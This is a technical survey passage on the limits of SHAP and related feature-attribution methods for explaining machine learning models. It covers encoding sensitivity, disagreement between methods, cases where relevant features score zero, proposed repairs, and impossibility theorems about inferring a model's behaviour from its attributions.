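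*Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (2025) applies RuleSHAP to blood pressure data from 10,000 people in the HELIUS health study. Its plots show a 95% interval for each SHAP value and mark the intervals that exclude zero. These intervals are point-wise, meaning that the 95% level applies to each one separately, so a reader who scans thousands of them should expect some to exclude zero by chance. More computation cannot narrow the intervals much, because most of their width comes from the limited information in the data.

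*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index of how stable explanations are under small disturbances, such as input noise, redundant features, retraining or a shift in the data. The index is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in the explanation. The authors report widespread instability in popular methods, including Shapley-based ones. But a method that gave every case the same explanation would get a perfect score, so the index can't show that an explanation is correct. The authors intend it to be used alongside tests of accuracy.

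### How features are encoded

Analysts must decide how to represent each feature, for example whether to enter age in years or in ranges. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) tested how such choices affect SHAP explanations, using XGBoost models to predict income and public health insurance from US census data for Virginia.

In one set of experiments, researchers grouped ages into ranges and retrained the model each time. For some people, age moved by as many as 20 places in the feature ranking. When age had ranked first, it often dropped three to five places. Some of this movement is legitimate, because a model given only broad age ranges may actually rely less on age.

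In the other set, Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only the data given to the explainer. For one person, age had a SHAP value of 0.99, the largest of any feature. After they divided ages into 12 equal ranges and replaced each age with the median for its range, the value fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place.

By choosing how to group values such as age or race, a company could hide discrimination from an auditor who sees only the processed data. Hwang and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the age-group boundaries that make age look least important. They also merged racial categories, and putting White and Black people in one category brought the importance of race close to zero on the insurance data.

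With two age ranges on the income data, the SHAP values still added up to the model's original decision for 88.6% of people, so about one explanation in nine contradicted the decision. With merged racial categories, the figure was at least 98%, which would make the manipulation much harder to notice from the totals.

In these cases, the software explains a process that coarsens the age and then runs the model, and its SHAP values may be exactly right for that process. Because SHAP has not miscalculated, more computation would make the values more precise, but they would still be misleading. An auditor needs the raw data and the code that processes it.

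Encoding also determines how many players there are. Software often splits a category into several yes-or-no columns, so one fact about smoking can appear as both "smoker = yes" and "smoker = no". Hwang and colleagues add up the SHAP values of these columns, but the total can differ from the value the category would get as one player. In the earlier example of a × b with a copied column c, the conditional values of b and c added up to 4 instead of 6.

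The shap package can group correlated features and compute Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value that averages only over orders that keep the members of each group together. In the copied-column example, the conditional Owen values are 6 for a and 3 each for b and c, so b and c together get their proper total of 6. Even with grouping, the interventional version still runs the model on impossible inputs. For the model ab + 10(b − c), the interventional values of b and c remain 46 and −40. The analyst also has to choose the groups, and different groups give different values.

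### Disagreement between methods

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), by Krishna and colleagues, reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they encountered conflicting explanations in their day-to-day work. This figure doesn't measure how often any two methods conflict.

Methods can disagree even when each one is calculated exactly. In the earlier linear model, 2a + 3b, suppose a averages 1 and b averages 2. For a case where a = 7 and b = 3, the SHAP values are 12 for a and 3 for b, so a ranks first. A gradient method measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes, which gives 2 for a and 3 for b, so b ranks first. The SHAP values are the better choice for explaining why the prediction is above average, and the gradients are better for finding which feature has more effect per unit.

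SHAP and LIME can differ because they weight the altered inputs differently. If they use the same altered inputs and each feature adds the same amount to every coalition, plain linear fits with either set of weights give the same numbers. When features interact, no linear formula fits all the coalitions, and the weights determine which ones it fits most closely. Using more samples makes each method's results more stable but doesn't remove this difference.

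Different versions of SHAP can also produce different values. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that values based on an all-zero baseline did not agree with those based on filling in absent features from real data. They estimated all eight versions in the same way and found little approximation error, so they attribute such differences to how the versions are defined.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with developers able to adjust the amount of disagreement. This could be useful to a team that wants a model with simpler behaviour. However, the training produces a different model, so the new agreement can't show which explanation of the original model was right. Two methods can also agree and both be wrong about what a user wants to know.

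## Features that settle a prediction but score zero

A feature that determines a prediction on its own can have a SHAP value of zero, even when the value is computed exactly. Since 2023, the computer scientists Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé have collected examples of this, and they argue that these examples show the usual definition of SHAP values is flawed.

### A two-feature tree

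*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) describes a regression tree with two features, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. If x₁ is 1, the tree outputs 1. If x₁ is 0, it outputs 3/2 when x₂ is 1 and −1/2 when x₂ is 0. The case to explain has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, so the output is 1. All four inputs are equally likely, so the features are independent and the interventional and conditional value functions agree.

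| Features known | Possible outputs | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | −1/2, 3/2, 1, 1 | 3/4 |
| x₁ only | 1, 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 3/2, 1 | 5/4 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Revealing x₁ first adds 1/4 to the expected output, and revealing it second subtracts 1/4, so its SHAP value is 0. Revealing x₂ first adds 1/2, and revealing it second adds nothing, so its SHAP value is 1/4. The two values add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, as completeness requires. Yet knowing that x₁ is 1 is enough to determine the output, and the output can't change unless x₁ changes.

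The exact zero is a coincidence of the numbers. Write c for the output when x₁ is 1, q for the output when only x₂ is 1, and p for the output when both are 0. The SHAP values are then

φ₁ = (4c − p − 3q)/8 and φ₂ = (q − p)/8

If q were 1.6 instead of 1.5, x₁ would get −0.04 instead of 0. The misleading ranking is much less sensitive to q. With the other outputs unchanged, x₂ gets the larger SHAP value in absolute terms for any q between 1 and 2.5. The second formula gives x₂ an eighth of the difference x₂ makes when x₁ is 0, although x₁ is 1 in the case being explained.

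### Explanations that guarantee a prediction

The critics use two definitions from logic to make their objection to these values precise. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Dropping any feature from the set loses the guarantee. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the prediction by taking other values while the rest stay fixed. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, describe abductive explanations as answers to "Why?" and contrastive explanations as answers to "Why not?".

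A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation or, equivalently, at least one contrastive explanation. In the tree, the only explanation of either kind is {x₁}, so x₂ is irrelevant.

Changing only features that are irrelevant in this sense cannot alter this prediction. The model may still use those features for other inputs, as the tree uses x₂ when x₁ is 0.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with three features, each either 0 or 1. The model outputs x₂ if x₁ is 1 and x₃ if x₁ is 0. When all three features are 1, the output is 1. Fixing x₁ and x₂ at those values guarantees that output, and so does fixing x₂ and x₃. All three features are therefore relevant, including x₃, which the model does not use in this case. The SHAP value of x₁ is nevertheless 0.

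This zero is easier to defend than the one in the tree, because switching x₁ to 0 would only make the model read x₃, which is also 1. x₃ counts as relevant even though the model doesn't read it when x₁ is 1. Relevance therefore describes which features would guarantee the output, and these can differ from the features the model used to produce it.

If x₂ is 0 and x₁ and x₃ are 1, the output is 0 and only x₁ and x₂ are relevant, but x₃ gets a SHAP value of 1/8.

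### From Boolean functions to smooth models

Huang and Marques-Silva originally set out to compare the SHAP software with exact SHAP values. On six datasets of yes-or-no features, the software ranked the features in the same order as the exact values in only 113 of 3,200 cases. They then tested whether the exact values were a good guide to relevance by checking all 65,536 functions of four yes-or-no features with a yes-or-no output. Each function has 16 possible inputs.

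| Problem | Functions with at least one such case |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero SHAP value | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature has a SHAP value of zero | 11.90% |
| A relevant feature has zero and an irrelevant one does not | 3.96% |

These percentages make the problems look more common than they are, since a function counts toward them if even one of its 16 cases is bad. Across the roughly one million individual cases, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in about 10%, and a relevant feature had a SHAP value of zero in at most 4%. In more than 1,500 cases, every irrelevant feature outranked every relevant one.

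Checking every function is feasible only for a few features, so Huang and Marques-Silva proved in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that functions with each of these problems exist for any number of features above a minimum of two or three. The proofs show how to build such functions, but not how often a learning algorithm would produce one.

Some of the early examples can also be criticized for treating class labels as quantities. One classifier has the classes 0, 1, 4 and 7. Its first feature alone determines the prediction, yet that feature's SHAP value is 0, while the other two features have values of 0.08 and −0.5. If the numbers are only names for the classes, their average is meaningless, and renumbering the classes would change the SHAP values. The regression tree avoids this objection because its outputs are real quantities.

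The tree's output still jumps between values, whereas many models are smooth. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, extended the results to models with continuous inputs and outputs. In one example, x₁ and x₂ range from −1/2 to 3/2, and the model outputs x₁ when x₁ is at least 1/2. Otherwise it outputs x₂ − 2 if x₂ is below 1/2 and x₂ + 1 if it isn't. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the SHAP value is 0 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂. But near that point, raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, while changing x₂ has no effect.

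Another of their models is Lipschitz-continuous, which means that its output can change by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input, so it has no jumps. The model always outputs 1 when x₁ is 1, and a parameter α controls its behaviour elsewhere. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the SHAP value of x₁ is 0 and that of x₂ is α, so increasing α can make the irrelevant feature's value arbitrarily large. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a survey of the whole series of results, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) set α to 1/4, which gives the same four coalition values as the tree. (The survey prints the values for α = 1/2.) The 2024 paper also proves that the problem can occur even in models that are differentiable any number of times.

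### How often this happens in trained models

These models were all built to demonstrate the problem. The best evidence about trained models comes from the six datasets in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. Huang and Marques-Silva trained a decision tree on each and computed exact SHAP values for every possible input. They found no relevant feature with a SHAP value of zero, but an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 995 of the 3,200 cases (31%). The rate ranged from 3% on one dataset to 59% on another.

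This is expected from the formulas for the two-feature tree, because an exact zero requires the outputs to balance perfectly, while a reversed ranking can occur across a wide range of outputs.

A case from the xd6 dataset shows how irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones. The rule behind xd6 puts nine features into three groups of three and outputs 1 if all the features in any group are 1. In this case the middle group is 1, 0, 1, the other six features are all 0, and the output is 0. The 0 in the middle group is enough to keep that group from making the output 1, so the two 1s beside it are irrelevant. But if either 1 is revealed before the 0, it makes an output of 1 more likely, so it gets a nonzero SHAP value. The two 1s rank second and third of the nine features, ahead of six relevant ones.

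The 31% figure shouldn't be applied to models in general. The datasets are artificial, built from logical rules, and have only six to ten features, and the calculations treat every input as equally likely. A credit model trained on real customers could have a much higher or lower rate.

### Does a zero have to mean "unimportant"?

SHAP values explain the gap between a prediction and the average prediction, and they do so correctly in the two-feature tree. Knowing only that x₂ is 1 raises the expected output, while the increase and decrease from x₁ cancel out, much as they did for light in the office example.

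The critics reply that the method's originators promised more, quoting Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 statement that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. But the dummy axiom behind that statement doesn't cover x₂, because x₂ adds 1/2 to the empty coalition. SHAP therefore satisfies its own axiom here but fails the critics' stricter condition that a feature's value must be zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

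Létoffé and colleagues define "misleading" in their survey as a failure to meet this condition. Their examples prove that SHAP values can mislead in this sense, but not that a reader who understands the comparison with the average will draw a false conclusion. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* puts the claim more carefully, calling Shapley values inadequate for "rule-based explainability".

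The objection is still serious, because many people assume that the feature with the largest SHAP value decided the case. In the tree, that feature is x₂, but a person who changed only x₂ to get a different output would get the same one. Impossibility theorems show that this kind of failure extends well beyond hand-built examples.

The survey quotes a 2025 defence of SHAP by Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik, who acknowledge that studies have found limitations but point to its wide use and its part in discoveries published in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity can't establish rigour, and they want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. They also reject the suggestion that experts can check the results, because such checks are prone to error for complex models. Independent experiments can confirm a discovery that SHAP first suggested,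 but a claim about which feature decided a case has little support if it rests on a SHAP ranking alone.

### A repaired value function

The critics propose to replace the value function and keep Shapley's formula, which they don't blame for the problem. Merrick and Taly had already traced some surprising attributions to the way researchers set up the game. In the critics' version, v(S) is 1 if the coalition S guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. For the two-feature tree, v(S) is 0 with nothing known, 1 with x₁ alone, 0 with x₂ alone and 1 with both. The new Shapley values are therefore 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

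A feature's repaired value is the share of all possible orders of adding the features in which that feature completes the guarantee. Shapley and Martin Shubik used the same kind of game in 1954 to measure a voter's power by how often that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

Létoffé and colleagues prove that the repaired value is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant. If adding a feature to a coalition completes a guarantee of the prediction, then some minimal set that guarantees the prediction within the enlarged coalition must contain that feature, which makes it relevant. Conversely, adding a relevant feature to the other members of one of its abductive explanations completes the guarantee.

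The repair has drawbacks. The new values add up to 1 instead of the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and they are never negative, so they can't show whether a feature pushed the output up or down. A coalition that makes the prediction 99% certain counts for no more than an empty one. The guarantee must also hold for every combination of feature values, including ones that never occur in reality.

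The repaired values also don't always reflect what the model did. In the three-feature example where every feature is 1, x₂ gets 2/3, and x₁ and x₃ get 1/6 each, even though the model uses x₁ to select which feature to read next and doesn't read x₃.

For numerical outputs, the analyst must also decide how large a difference counts as a change. For the two-feature tree, *Towards trustable SHAP scores* counts outputs as the same if they differ by at most 0.5. The output 3/2 differs from 1 by exactly 0.5, so under this rule x₂ = 1 would also guarantee the prediction, and each feature would get a score of 1/2. The paper nevertheless treats 3/2 as a changed output. The 2026 survey requires exact equality for the tree, which does give scores of 1 and 0.

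Létoffé and colleagues also tried a milder repair, in which v(S) is the probability that the prediction stays the same when only the features in S are fixed. For the two-feature tree, this gives 1/2 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. They tested it on six decision trees with numbered classes from their earlier case studies. The ordinary SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and the milder version never did. Much of the trouble in those trees seems to have come from treating labels as quantities. The milder repair isn't guaranteed to work in general, because it turns every model into one with a yes-or-no output, and such models can have the same problems.

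### Comparing the rankings

Létoffé and colleagues prove that the stricter repair is NP-hard to compute, even for a class of Boolean circuits whose ordinary SHAP values can be computed efficiently. In *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) therefore estimate it with nuSHAP, a program that samples random orders of arrival.

nuSHAP also replaces the guarantee with a test on a sample of inputs. A coalition passes if every sampled input that matches the case on those features received the same prediction. It can therefore pass merely because the sample contains no counterexample. As the paper acknowledges, the resulting explanations are accurate about the data but not necessarily about the model.

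Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP by giving both programs the same sampled inputs and using each to explain 50 cases from each of ten tabular datasets and 20 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The models ranged from logistic regression to a neural network. The researchers measured agreement between the two programs' top five features with rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 for lists with no features in common to 1 for identical lists and gives the most weight to the highest ranks.

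The table gives the average overlap when SHAP values are ranked with their signs and by absolute size. The last column gives the average that two random rankings would produce under the standard formula, cut off after five ranks.

| Dataset | Features | Signed | Absolute | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| mux6 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| corral | 6 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
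| dna | 180 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| spambase | 57 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| adult | 14 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| connect_4 | 42 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| spectf | 44 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| clean1 | 166 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| coil2000 | 85 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both the 2025 paper and the 2026 survey conclude from these results that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two programs. That is true of MNIST but not of the other datasets. On iris the rankings are close, and on spambase the overlap is more than ten times what chance would produce. Coil2000 has the lowest overlap of the tabular datasets, but it is still well above chance. Agreement varies widely from case to case, with overlaps on spambase from 0.05 to 0.94 by absolute size.

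The 2025 paper also calls it surprising that the overlap never reaches 1. Under the standard formula, the overlap can't reach 1 because the weights on the first five ranks add up to only 0.97, or 0.94 for iris, which has only four features. The highest overlaps on corral, mux6 and iris equal these limits, so the two programs apparently ranked the top features identically in at least some cases.

SHAP and nuSHAP use different value functions, so their rankings can differ without either being wrong. Marques-Silva and colleagues nonetheless treat each difference as a SHAP error. The low overlaps on the larger datasets are still a good reason not to use a SHAP ranking to find the features that guarantee a prediction.

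## Impossibility theorems on predicting how a model responds to change

A SHAP value alone doesn't show whether raising a feature would raise or lower the model's output. Kumar and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that has only one feature, so correlations and interactions between features can't be the cause. The model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard normal distribution. Its average output is 0, so a person with x = 1, whose output is 2, has a SHAP value of +2. If they want a higher score, the positive value may encourage them to raise x. But 2 is the model's maximum output, and raising x to 2 would lower the output to 1.

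People at x = 0 and x = 2 both get an output of 1 and a SHAP value of +1, but raising x a little would help the person at 0 and hurt the person at 2. The size of a SHAP value is no better than its sign as a guide to the effect of a change. Moving the person at x = 1, whose SHAP value is +2, back to the average x of 0 lowers the output by only 1. Even so, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls interventional SHAP values the natural choice for debugging and "mechanism discovery".

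The sign of a SHAP value can also depend on the background data. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the model x₁ − x₂² and a person with x₂ = 4. If x₂ ranges evenly from 2 to 5 in the background data, x₂² averages 13 and the SHAP value for x₂ is −16 + 13 = −3. If x₂ ranges evenly from 2 to 8, x₂² averages 28 and the SHAP value is +12. The model is the same in both cases, and its slope in x₂ at x₂ = 4 is −8.

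### Choosing between two descriptions of a model

These examples show that the sign of a SHAP value does not reliably indicate which way the model's output will move when the feature increases. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that no rule for predicting this works in general, even if it also uses the size of the SHAP value or the values of the other features.

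The theorems apply to a reader who sees the attributions for one case and has to choose between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near it, for example that the output rises as income rises or that it falls. "Near" means that income changes by no more than a chosen distance δ while the other features stay fixed. The reader may use any rule that turns attributions into an answer, including a randomized one.

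Bilodeau and colleagues score a rule by its specificity and sensitivity, much as doctors score a diagnostic test. Specificity is the probability of answering "rising" when the output rises, and sensitivity is the probability of answering "falling" when it falls. Each score is the lowest such probability over all models that fit the description. A perfect rule scores 1 on both. A guesser's two scores always add up to 1. For example, tossing a fair coin scores 1/2 on both, and always answering "falling" scores 0 on specificity and 1 on sensitivity.

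The main theorem covers every attribution method that has two properties, completeness and linearity. Whatever rule the reader uses,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so the two scores never add up to more than a guesser's. The theorem also applies to other pairs of descriptions, such as "the output responds to this feature" and "it doesn't". That choice matters to someone checking whether a diagnostic model relies on a watermark in an X-ray.

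Linearity applies to models that add up separate functions, one for each feature. It requires each feature to get the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Interventional SHAP values have both properties, and integrated gradients have them under mild conditions. Integrated gradients average the network's slope for each feature along a straight path from a baseline input to the case being explained, then multiply that average by the feature's change along the path.

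### Why the theorem holds

Two small models are enough to show the idea. Each has one feature, x, and its output follows straight lines between the points in this table:

| x | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising model | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Falling model | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The case to explain is x = 0, and the background data are the points −1 and 1. Both models output 0 at x = 0 and −1 at each background point, so the SHAP value of x is 0 − (−1) = 1 in both models. Near 0, however, one model's output rises with x and the other's falls.

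The reader sees the same prediction, the same average and the same SHAP value for both models. Suppose the reader answers "falling" with probability r when the SHAP value is 1. They are then right about the falling model with probability r and about the rising model with probability 1 − r. These probabilities add up to 1, so the worst-case scores can't add up to more than 1.

The general proof uses the same freedom. A one-feature model's SHAP value is its output for the case minus its average output, and the average depends partly on what the model does far from the case. Bilodeau and colleagues fix any behaviour they like in a region around the case, make the model a straight line outside that region, and tilt the line until the average produces the SHAP value they want. The rising model's SHAP value would be −3 if its output at −1 and 1 were 3, and 0 if that output were 0. Its slope at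 x = 0 could be the same in both cases.

Adding features doesn't help the reader, because the two models in the proof can ignore all but one of them. Since the attribution method is linear and complete, the ignored features get attributions of zero in both models.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary near the case, and the background data must include some values outside the chosen neighbourhood. A single training example there can be enough. Second, the class of possible models must include those used in the proof, which behave as required near the case and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLU units meet this condition because a large enough network can reproduce any piecewise linear function exactly. Linear models don't meet it, and for them a reader can recover the coefficient from the SHAP value, as the example 2a + 3b showed.

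The proof also assumes that features vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to features with more than a few distinct values, which still excludes yes-or-no features. One of their motivating examples therefore fits the theorem poorly. They quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' relative survival, but a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't. The study's inference is still unsafe for a different reason, because contributions can cancel, as they did for light in the office example.

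### Conditional SHAP values

Bilodeau and colleagues state in their appendix that the theorem covers only the interventional version of SHAP. They expect similar results for conditional SHAP values but say the proof would need a different technique.

The impossibility proof doesn't extend to conditional SHAP values because they can violate linearity when features are correlated. For example, if a model outputs feature b and the data contain an exact copy of b, linearity would require the copy to get zero credit, but conditional SHAP values split the credit equally between the two.

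Conditional SHAP values have the same problem. The rising and falling models give the same output for the case being explained and for every background point. If the analyst adds other features that both models ignore, the output is 0 when x is known and −1 when it isn't, however the new features are correlated with x, so the conditional SHAP values are also identical for the two models. More generally, when the background is a finite set of examples, the conditional function never evaluates the model between those examples, so it gives no information about how the output changes there.

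### How often the sign misleads

A rule that failed for only a few strange models would still have a bad worst-case score. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculate how often the sign is wrong in a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with n fixed and a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They explain the prediction at x = 1, using background data in which xⁿ averages between 1/2 and 1. The proof also assumes that x averages 0. Under these conditions, the SHAP value and the slope have opposite signs for at least a quarter of the models.

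Let n = 2 and let x² average 0.75. If a = 1, the output at x = 1 is 0 and the average output is 0.75, so the SHAP value is −0.75, even though the slope there is +1. In general, the slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1 and the SHAP value is a/4 − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 1/2 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. Since a almost never exceeds 4, the SHAP value is almost always negative, and using its sign to predict whether the output rises or falls works no better than always predicting a fall.

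A reader who knew the form of the model could solve a/4 − 1 = −0.75 to get a = 1, and then calculate the slope exactly. For this family of models, the SHAP value is enough to find the slope, but only for someone who already knows a great deal about the model.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on neural networks, training ten on each of five tabular datasets (wine origins, credit approvals, chess outcomes, proteins in E. coli and the ages of abalone) and three image datasets. For 20 test cases per network, they shifted one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs. This gave them the true answers to two questions: whether raising the feature gives a higher average output than lowering it, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. They then tried to answer both questions by checking whether the attribution, or its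 absolute size, exceeded each of 40 thresholds.

SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the case) and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks but failed on many others. On images, every method was near chance.

The test for direction was strict in one respect, because SHAP would fail it even on a linear model. In the model 2a + 3b, a gets a negative SHAP value whenever it is below average, although raising a always raises the output. Dividing the SHAP value by a's difference from its average corrects this, but the experiments used the undivided value. Bilodeau and colleagues chose their rule because practitioners read the sign of an attribution as the direction of the effect. The results are good evidence against that practice, but they don't show how well a more careful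 reading would work on trained networks.

The image results are weaker evidence about SHAP in particular, because each question was about a single pixel while the SHAP software estimated its values by blocking out groups of pixels, and because no other method succeeded either.

### Running the model instead

Someone with access to the model can change the input and run it again. A single run shows what the model would output if one applicant's debt were 5% lower. Checking whether the output responds to a feature anywhere in a range takes more runs and requires some limit on how abruptly the output can change.

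Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for this approach. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the input, the feature may move by up to δ, and the analyst wants to detect any change in the output of at least ε. The analyst tries n random values in the range and declares the model sensitive if the output ever changes. This never raises a false alarm, and they give its sensitivity as

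1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

This works because the output can change only so abruptly. If it changes by ε at some point, it must also differ from its original value at all nearby points, so random values have a fair chance of including one of them.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.4, and five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. If several features may all change together, the fraction is raised to the power of the number of features. With ten features it falls to about 0.0001, and by the paper's estimate a sensitivity of 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the number of runs any method needs grows exponentially with the number of features.

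The formula is too optimistic if the change occurs at the edge of the range, because about half of the nearby points fall outside the range. With ten features and a change in one corner, the chance of a hit on each run is about a thousand times smaller. An evenly spaced grid avoids this problem. With three values for each of the ten features, the grid has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 points, and running the model on all of them is certain to reveal any change of the required size.

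These are large numbers, but computing exact interventional SHAP values for ten features with 100 background examples itself takes about 100,000 model runs. Direct queries can therefore take fewer runs and answer the analyst's actual question. However, they require access to the model, which a rejected applicant with a list of reasons doesn't have.

### What other theorems rule out

Other impossibility theorems concern the attributions themselves rather than what a reader can infer from them. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove that no attribution method can guarantee both weak dependence and completeness for networks whose output is piecewise linear. Weak dependence means that two inputs in the same linear region get the same attributions, which seems natural because the output responds to changes in exactly the same way at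 both. The result holds even for a looser form of completeness, which only requires that the output be recoverable from the attributions and the input.

The conflict arises because a linear function of ten features has eleven parameters, ten slopes and a constant, and ten attributions can't represent all eleven. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a model that computes x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. The table gives their results for integrated gradients at three inputs, along with SHAP values for the same baseline of (0, 0).

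| Input | Slopes | Integrated gradients | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3, 1 | 2.5, 3.5 | 3, 3 |
| (2, 2) | 3, 1 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| (4, 4) | 3, 1 | 10, 6 | 8, 8 |

The output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at all three inputs. Integrated gradients rank the two features differently from one input to the next, and SHAP always gives them a tie. Srinivas and Fleuret's solution is to also give attributions to the constants inside the network.

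Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and plain gradients, all approximate a complex model with a linear one. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use and how they measure error. Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem: an explanation that fits well on one set of altered inputs must fit badly on another, unless the model is as simple as the explanation.

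For the model x² with x between −1 and 1, the straight line with the smallest maximum error is the constant 1/2, which is off by 1/2 at −1, 0 and 1. A line that fits the model around x = 1 must therefore have a larger error elsewhere. The tangent at x = 1, which is 2x − 1, is off by 4 at x = −1.

This theorem rules out an explanation that is accurate everywhere, but few people expect one. It still allows an explanation that is accurate near the case, which is all that LIME is designed to provide. Bilodeau and colleagues' result is more damaging to SHAP because the failure they prove occurs near the case.

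*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) calls an attribution method recourse sensitive if, whenever a person could get a good enough result by changing their features within some limit, the attributions point in a direction that would achieve it. It calls a method robust if small changes in the input never make the attributions jump. The paper proves that, for any reasonable definition of a good enough result, there is a continuous model for which no method is both.

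The model can be as simple as x². Suppose everyone wants to raise the output by at least 2 and can move x by at most 2 in either direction. Moving left works for anyone with x ≤ 0.5, and moving right works for anyone with x ≥ −0.5. For its sign to show a direction that works, the attribution must be negative below −0.5 and positive above 0.5. If it is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere between them, and a person at that point gets no direction although both would work.

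Fokkema and colleagues give an example inspired by van Erven's trouble with a photo for a Dutch transport card. A checker squares the difference in average brightness between the person and the background, and rejects the picture if the result is too small. Either darkening or lightening the background can fix a rejected picture. For one such picture, SHAP, LIME and the gradient methods all produced flat maps that showed no useful change.

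This theorem guarantees only that a robust method fails somewhere. For x², the gradient fails only at x = 0, but SHAP does much worse. If x² averages 1 in the background data, a person at x = −3 gets a SHAP value of +8. If they took this as advice to raise x, a small increase would lower their output from 9.

Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness before recourse, since recourse is the purpose of the explanation. An explanation that finds the nearest input with a good enough result always provides recourse when recourse is possible. It is also robust if the acceptable inputs form a convex region, as they do for a linear classifier. Listing several options instead of one also avoids the conflict, because people about midway between two acceptable regions learn that they can move toward either.

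When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rely on different ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking can then reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. For example, if one good model relies more on income and another relies more on debt-to-income ratio, any fixed order of the two features contradicts one of the models.

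In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models makes the ranking stable, but features with equal roles then tie. SHAP may describe each of the 25 models correctly, so this is a warning to people who want to learn about the data from one model, not to those who want to learn about that model. (Caraker and colleagues also say that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity incompatible. SHAP has both properties, and the theorem is about what follows from having them.)

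### What the reader would need to know

The worst-case standard is demanding, and gradients don't meet it either. Bilodeau and colleagues contrast SHAP with gradients, and prove that gradients perfectly separate sensitive from insensitive models if the neighbourhood is small enough. But in their proof, the size of the neighbourhood depends on the model. For any fixed size, a model can have zero gradient at the case being explained and rise steeply just beside it. SHAP still has an additional weakness. The gradient of a given smooth model becomes reliable as the neighbourhood shrinks, but a SHAP value still depends on background data far away.

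The richness of the model class is also open to dispute, because training on real data might rarely produce the models in the proof, even though a large network can represent them. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that infinitely many models serve as counterexamples, but that doesn't show how often such models occur in practice. Their experiments are better evidence of this, though only for the rule they tested.

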